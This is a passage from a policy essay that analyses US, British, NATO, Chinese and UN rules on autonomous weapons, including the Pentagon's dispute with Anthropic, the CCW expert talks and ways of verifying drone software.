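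The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for weapons that find their target only after launch. These still count as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The directive doesn't give a figure for that probability. If other armoured vehicles enter the area at random, on average once an hour, the chance that none has arrived is about 85% ten minutes after the commander saw the column, but 14% after two hours. A careful officer is unlikely to treat these as the same kind of attack, but the definition doesn't clearly separate them.

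### Three signatures, twice

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

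The reviewing officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else in the area, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs a new review. The officials decide whether commanders may have a weapon that attacks without approval, but they never approve individual attacks.

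Four kinds of weapons are exempt from this review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft; and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against objects. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target materiel, so a machine built to find and shoot people would have to go through the review.

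That limit protects people less than it seems to, because materiel often has people inside. A Patriot battery guarding troops would normally fit the exemption, and in 2003 Patriots killed three allied airmen by shooting down their aircraft.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since enacted a provision on being notified of these waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

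The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber weapons and any system that is not itself a weapon. Decision-support software such as Maven seems to belong in the last group. The policy may therefore give less protection to an officer who approves a target on Maven's list than to the crew of an armed drone, although the software may have contributed more to the choice of target. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap but greatly increase the number of systems that need a review.

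### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 an argument about this policy began over a software contract. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required companies selling AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Anthropic refused to remove its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including declaring the company a risk to its supply chain.

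Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the military's own. With the required approvals, the directive would permit a weapon that the contract forbade. "Any lawful use" could also include weapons that select their own targets, since no American law requires a person to choose each one.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the company argued that its technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first argument supports a restriction that ends once the software passes a good enough test, while the second supports one that remains regardless of test results.

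The Pentagon has a reasonable reply to both, which is that officers who answer to an elected government should decide how to use a weapon, and its supplier should not. A company that can forbid one use today might withdraw its software during a war. But a supplier may know better than its customer how a model fails, and a duty to accept all lawful uses gives it little chance to act on that knowledge.

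The two sides were also arguing about the term "fully autonomous", which the directive does not define or use as a category, though it distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, links the dispute to this lack of agreed meanings and recommends updating the existing definitions. Anthropic could have considered the missile that picks one ship from a selected flotilla fully autonomous while the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Both could then have signed the same sentence without agreeing on whether it covered that missile.

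### When AI initiates the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to strike. It did not announce the change, and the public can read only a 2018 version, but Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text. A chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

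Much depends on what counts as an "action", which the passages that Bloomberg quotes don't settle. Few people would object if the software ordered a satellite to take another picture of a bridge. But if it launches the drone, a machine has taken over activation, the one decision that a person certainly made in every earlier example.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize anything. Other passages warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and according to an appendix, automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be true of present systems, and it is consistent with the chapter, which is about future systems.

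### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

The memorandum sets the policy that the new version must follow but does not specify what a human must decide. It calls for quick adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them when necessary. It requires adherence to the chain of command and holds commanders accountable. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". The 2023 text could satisfy the memorandum, but so could a directive that let commanders launch an autonomous weapon and correct it afterwards.

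The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. This clause seems to respond to the Anthropic dispute. Another requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Suppliers will find it hard to add their own limits to whatever limits the revised directive contains.

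A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth a letter with six questions (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He objects mainly to haste, arguing that if the Pentagon shortens its tests, the weapons may kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in countries that host American bases. An enemy might even cause such an accident on purpose, for example by tricking a drone into attacking a village near an American airfield in the hope that the host government would close the airfield. This is a better argument than the general complaint that machines make mistakes, because it gives even an officer who cares only about winning a reason to test thoroughly.

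The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was apparently no public report of a new directive, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have quietly revised the directive, as it did the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

Auditors have looked at how well the department follows its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system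 once it was in use. The office that teaches those tenets had filled only three of its ten posts.

Ten projects are too few to say much about the other 290, and some were at an early stage. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service, which needs staff. A government can weaken such a rule without changing its text. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office in charge of operational testing by two thirds.

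### Congress and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and makes it more concrete. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

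The clause on supervision could matter more than the familiar phrase. If it means that an operator must be able to stop the weapon throughout its flight, an American version of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would be illegal, and so would the tank-hunting drone once a jammer cut its link. If it means only that the weapon must have a stop function when it is built, a jammed drone would still comply. The same bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the senators probably did not intend the stricter reading.

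The bill's prospects are uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a motion to take it up failed in the Senate in July, by 50 votes to 46. The House passed its own version that month, by 216 to 212. The House version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but would leave the Pentagon more freedom. In mid-November, staff of the two committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again.

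Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to start work by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon will propose a commander by 7 January. Vincent writes that such a command needs a law from Congress. But Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, thinks the president can create it under existing law, though some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation.

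The command would not change what a human has to decide. Its approved mission is to build and supply cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. But it would give those weapons a powerful advocate inside the Pentagon, and none of the milestones Vincent lists covers testing or human judgment.

### How much speed does an army need?

People who want looser rules argue mainly that speed matters, both in battle and in procurement. A person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile, and an army may take so long to approve a weapon that the enemy has already changed its own weapons.

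The directive hardly slows combat. Ship and base defences are exempt from the senior review, and no operator has to approve their shots. The risk that jamming will cut a drone off from its operator is also a weak objection to the directive, because drones with terminal guidance need no special approval.

The argument from procurement is better. In Ukraine both armies keep changing their drones to get round the other side's jammers. If every substantial change to a target profile needed three signatures in Washington, American drones might always lag behind. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. But hiring more testers could speed up a slow review, whereas dropping the review would save time but leave the mistakes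 to be discovered in combat.

What adversaries do is a reason to have good weapons, but less clearly a reason to copy their rules. Russia gains little military advantage from a drone that hits the wall beside a petrol station. If a weapon without a link to its operator finds more tanks than it misses and rarely hits anything else, an army that refuses to use it will lose more soldiers. But the enemy's use of such a weapon is no reason to adopt it if it often hits tractors or the army's own vehicles, and an army can only find out how well it performs by testing it.

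Escalation is a more serious worry than error in the months before a war, when opposing forces watch each other across a border. If a sentry shoots at a patrol by mistake, officers on both sides usually have a few hours to find out what happened. Two groups of autonomous weapons that return fire automatically could destroy each other in minutes, and each government would then have to explain its losses to an angry public. A rule that requires a human only to activate the weapons would not prevent this, because both sides would have activated theirs days earlier, in calmer conditions.

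Gallego fears that war will become easier to choose. He told NOTUS that with humans out of the chain of decisions, "it becomes easier to kill people". This is hard to test, and the same could have been said of aircraft. Troops' gradual loss of skill is easier to measure, and the Senate bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects their "essential warfighter skills", a proposal with sponsors from both parties. An officer who has spent years accepting a program's targets may still be legally free to reject one but no longer know how to tell when it is wrong.

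Horowitz isn't very worried about the revision, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. That seems sensible, because soldiers have a stronger reason to demand a drone that doesn't attack them than to demand one that spares strangers.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's 2017 statement that it had no plans for fully autonomous weapons did not specify what a human must decide when using other weapons. The defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. A British officer could therefore probably launch the tank-hunting drone into its square and still satisfy the policy. The ministry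 reportedly plans to relax its position, but the policy is already permissive on this point, so a change would matter most if it accepted weapons whose users had set no meaningful limits.

The principles NATO adopted in 2021 apply to military AI in general. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not specify which decisions a person must make, which would be difficult because the members disagree about it.

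China's call for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons sounds stricter, but its definitions leave the most important weapons now in use between "unacceptable" and "acceptable". Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks defines an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal, no human controls it at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that has no link to an operator but attacks only vehicles lacks at least one of these features, so it is not unacceptable. It is not acceptable either, because the paper requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

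### Which decisions remain

Several of these texts do not assign decisions explicitly, so some entries in the table are inferences from what they require.

| Rule | Particular target | Type of target | Area and time | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US directive, semi-autonomous weapons | Human selects the target or its group | Human | Human | Human |
| US directive, autonomous weapons | Machine may select | Human | Human | Human |
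| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 (future systems) | Machine may select | Human, through the commander's priorities | Commander is responsible for timing | Unclear, since AI may initiate actions |
| Senate draft bill | Machine may select, but an operator must be able to stop it | Human | Human | Human, and always for nuclear weapons |
| British policy of 2022 | Machine may select | Human, unless someone supervises the attack | Human, unless someone supervises the attack | Human |
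| NATO principles | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but a human must be responsible |
| China's "acceptable" weapons | Machine may select, but people must be able to suspend it | Not specified | Not specified | Human, by implication |

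## What would an international agreement require?

A government can rewrite its own army's rules, as President Trump told the Pentagon to do in June. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to change and could cover both sides of a war. Since 2014, governments have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

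Under the Convention's consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposed ban can stop all the other parties from adopting it there. It does not need this power to protect itself, because a new protocol binds only the parties that accept it. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, says that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, though this leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions agreed a treaty outside the Convention in 2008.

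### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest.

The ban on unpredictable weapons covers those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It would protect the link between intent and attack most directly, since commanders can hardly intend a strike they could not have anticipated. It would rule out a drone with a learned target profile that nobody had tested on farm vehicles, at least over farmland. But a commander whose manual gives a 2% error rate can anticipate that the drone will hit some tractors, without knowing which. The ban sets no maximum error rate, so two governments could disagree about whether it covers that drone.

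The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. A human would then still make the choice to attack a particular person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

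This rule would keep a tank-hunting drone from targeting a soldier who walks beside a tank, but not from killing the crew inside. The reason for the distinction is that a soldier on foot can surrender in a second, while a tank crew rarely surrenders. An army that followed the rule would lose some military advantage on a stretch of front where nearly everyone is an enemy soldier, like the one in Kokhanovskyy's account. That loss seems acceptable as long as no sensor can reliably recognize a surrender.

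The ICRC would also restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because the status of such objects is unlikely to change between launch and strike. The Russian drones that Beskrestnov describes, which look for locomotives, warehouses and fuel tankers, would break this restriction. It would not protect the farmer whose tractor looks like a tank, because the commander did send the drone to attack tanks, so only the rule on predictability could help him.

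### What the experts agreed in September

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

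The group spent much of its effort on the definition. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June draft, which described a weapon whose built-in technology "can identify, select, and engage a target" without any action by its operator. On the last day, the chair stated for the record how the group understood two phrases in the final version, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

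The definition includes the phrase "is capable of". Some delegations had wanted to define these weapons by their intended purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt that. The difference matters for a missile like the Exocet. Its makers designed it to hit a ship that somebody had chosen, so a definition by purpose would leave it out. But an Exocet that has lost its lock can search again and attack another ship, as happened to the Atlantic Conveyor, so a definition by capability might well include it.

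The other phrase is "specific group of targets". The definition excludes weapons that attack such a group. The chair explained that this means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets does not count if the weapon finds its own targets within it. Without the word "specific", a government could have called all the tanks in a province a group of targets and claimed that its tank-hunting drones were not autonomous weapons. In a separate United Nations transcript, Nigeria supported adding the word for clarity.

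A 2024 draft had gone further by counting weapons as autonomous if they needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 welcomed this wording in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). It might have covered weapons whose operator approves every target on a screen without investigating any of them. The chair's summary in September 2026 included nothing similar.

The wording on human control also changed. The December draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the following September, this had become "control and human judgment". In the earlier wording, "human" describes both nouns. The new order could let a government argue that software exercises the control and that a person exercised judgment earlier, at launch. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred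 the old order but could accept the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. The change may therefore have little legal effect, though whoever requested it presumably expected it to be useful.

Before the adoption, Turkey said that these words set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits that a human authorized beforehand. Turkey gave self-protection and navigation as examples, but other governments could extend the same reading to a two-hour search for tanks.

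The elements also cover testing, legal review and responsibility. A session transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that the chair weakened one of these requirements a day before the adoption. The earlier wording would have required armies to ensure that people understand the weapon. The chair thought this too difficult to ensure and changed the wording to require only that the weapon's workings be understandable. A commander who had not read the manual would therefore no longer violate the requirement.

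Other provisions disappeared altogether. One told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair deleted it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The restriction to objects that are military by nature, present in earlier drafts, was gone by July. Шподарева reports that American and Russian delegates, who spent about 15 hours amending the text, removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. This deletion probably matters most for projected intent, because the requirement would have given a person some say over each target.

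Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. The remaining text largely restates existing law, and Turkey insisted on record that every "must" in it only restates existing law. A binding treaty with this text might therefore change less than a non-binding declaration that included the ICRC's two additions and that armies followed.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

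In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a stronger resolution. The ICRC, quoted by A News, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee includes all 193 UN members and needs only a majority, which is why it could approve something that the Convention's 128 parties could not agree on. But the resolution cannot oblige any state to negotiate.

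The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to The Next Web's *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* (2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers such as the European Union and blocked formal negotiations all week, so diplomats had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November.

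The deal gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". That may matter less than the deal's use of "instrument" instead of "convention". In 2019, at Russia's urging, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a treaty.

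Accounts of the decision differ slightly. The Next Web, citing Politico, says the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, while Løvold quotes the words "binding protocol" as one possible outcome. A News reports that the experts may recommend what legal force the instrument should have. All agree that the decision doesn't promise a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". That is true, but any one of the parties will again be able to block such an instrument in 2028.

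### Who wanted a treaty

Seven countries proposed negotiations before the conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) cites a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries supported the proposal, and Antena 3 puts the number above 100. Fewer had committed to a particular text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the Convention, barely more than half of its members.

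Austria said at a preparatory meeting in September that it wanted legal clarity in place of many national interpretations, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the questions the experts had left open. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, whom Шподарева quotes, pointed out that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

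Russia gave its reasons at the same September meeting, saying that existing law already fully covers these weapons, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm of war. Russia is right that existing law applies, but it leaves gaps, especially when a commander takes reckless risks. The argument about reduced harm supports allowing weapons that work well, which a ban on unpredictable weapons would not affect.

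The positions of the other doubters are less clear. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The Guardian also lists France and Germany, but Politico reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany backed an "international instrument". Britain had said in September that it wanted to preserve the consensus and keep the work within the Convention. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control that week, but still declined to commit to a treaty. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith, whereas the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept.

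The Guardian lists China among the countries willing to accept a new protocol. That may commit China to little, because few weapons meet its definition of an unacceptable weapon.

### Two drones under the proposed rules

Suppose an operator marks a tank on the screen, a jammer cuts the link, and the drone finishes the attack alone. Another crew sends a drone with no link to search an area for military vehicles.

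| Rule | Drone finishing an attack on a marked target | Drone searching an area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' definition | Not covered if it can only follow the marked object; probably covered if it can also pick another | Covered |
| Ban on unpredictable effects | Passes easily | Depends on the tests, the traffic, the area and the time limit |
| ICRC's ban on targeting people | Does not apply if the definition leaves the drone out | Passes if the profile contains only vehicles |
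| ICRC's restriction to objects military by nature | Does not apply if the definition leaves the drone out | May hunt tanks, but not lorries |
| "Control and human judgment" | The operator's choice satisfies it | Unclear; on Turkey's reading, limits set before launch may be enough |
| Deleted check by a human before the strike | The operator made it when marking the tank | Fails |

Defining autonomous weapons by capability leads to an odd result if the first drone can also search. On the chair's explanation, a weapon is classified by what it can do, so this drone seems to be an autonomous weapon even when its operator has marked the target. The ICRC's restriction would then forbid the operator to use it against a lorry full of soldiers, even though a human had watched the soldiers climb in and chosen that lorry. An operator with a simpler drone could lawfully make the same attack.

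Negotiators could avoid this by applying the rules to how a crew uses a drone on a particular flight. But the difference between a lawful and an unlawful flight would then be a setting in the software, which nobody outside the unit could see.

### Checking the software

Inspectors under the nuclear arms treaties could count and measure missiles. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors, and if it did, they would find the same camera and small computer in an autonomous drone as in a human-controlled one. An army could convert one into the other with a software update the night before an attack.

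Letting inspectors read the programs would help somewhat, but Turkey has said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could instead record a digital fingerprint, a short number that is calculated from a program and changes if anyone alters it. They could later check whether a drone in the field carries the version its government declared, without learning how that version works. This would be difficult in a war like the one in Ukraine, where makers revise their software constantly. A matching fingerprint shows only that the program is the declared one, and a drone using a learned profile may still attack things nobody expected it to.

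Inspectors could also test a drone's behaviour by marking a vehicle as its target, hiding that vehicle during the flight and seeing whether the drone attacks another. But a dishonest maker could program the drone to behave well on a test range. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes until the test ended.

Wreckage may be better evidence. Suppose that one drone in 20 fails to explode and leaves a computer that investigators can read. A single illegal attack would then probably go undetected, but after 50 attacks the chance that investigators have at least one such computer is

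1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

An army could hide an experiment much more easily than a campaign. The country under attack would usually collect the wreckage, but its enemy would accuse it of inventing the evidence. A neutral laboratory would therefore need access to the weapons' computers.

Some rules are also easier to check than others. To find out whether a commander exercised enough judgment, investigators would have to know what happened in a command post on the other side of the front. Violating a ban on certain kinds of target leaves more evidence. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia said the drone's code showed that it had been trained to recognize propane tanks. But code for recognizing people doesn't prove that a drone targets them, because the drone may use it to avoid them. Investigators would have to find the instruction that determines what the drone does when it detects someone.

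The easiest rule to check would require any drone that can search for targets to carry a receiver for a recall order. A receiver doesn't prove that the drone would obey, but a wreck with target-recognition software and no antenna would be strong evidence of a violation. The rule would need an exception for missiles that use such software only to recognize one stored target, and governments would certainly argue about which missiles qualify.
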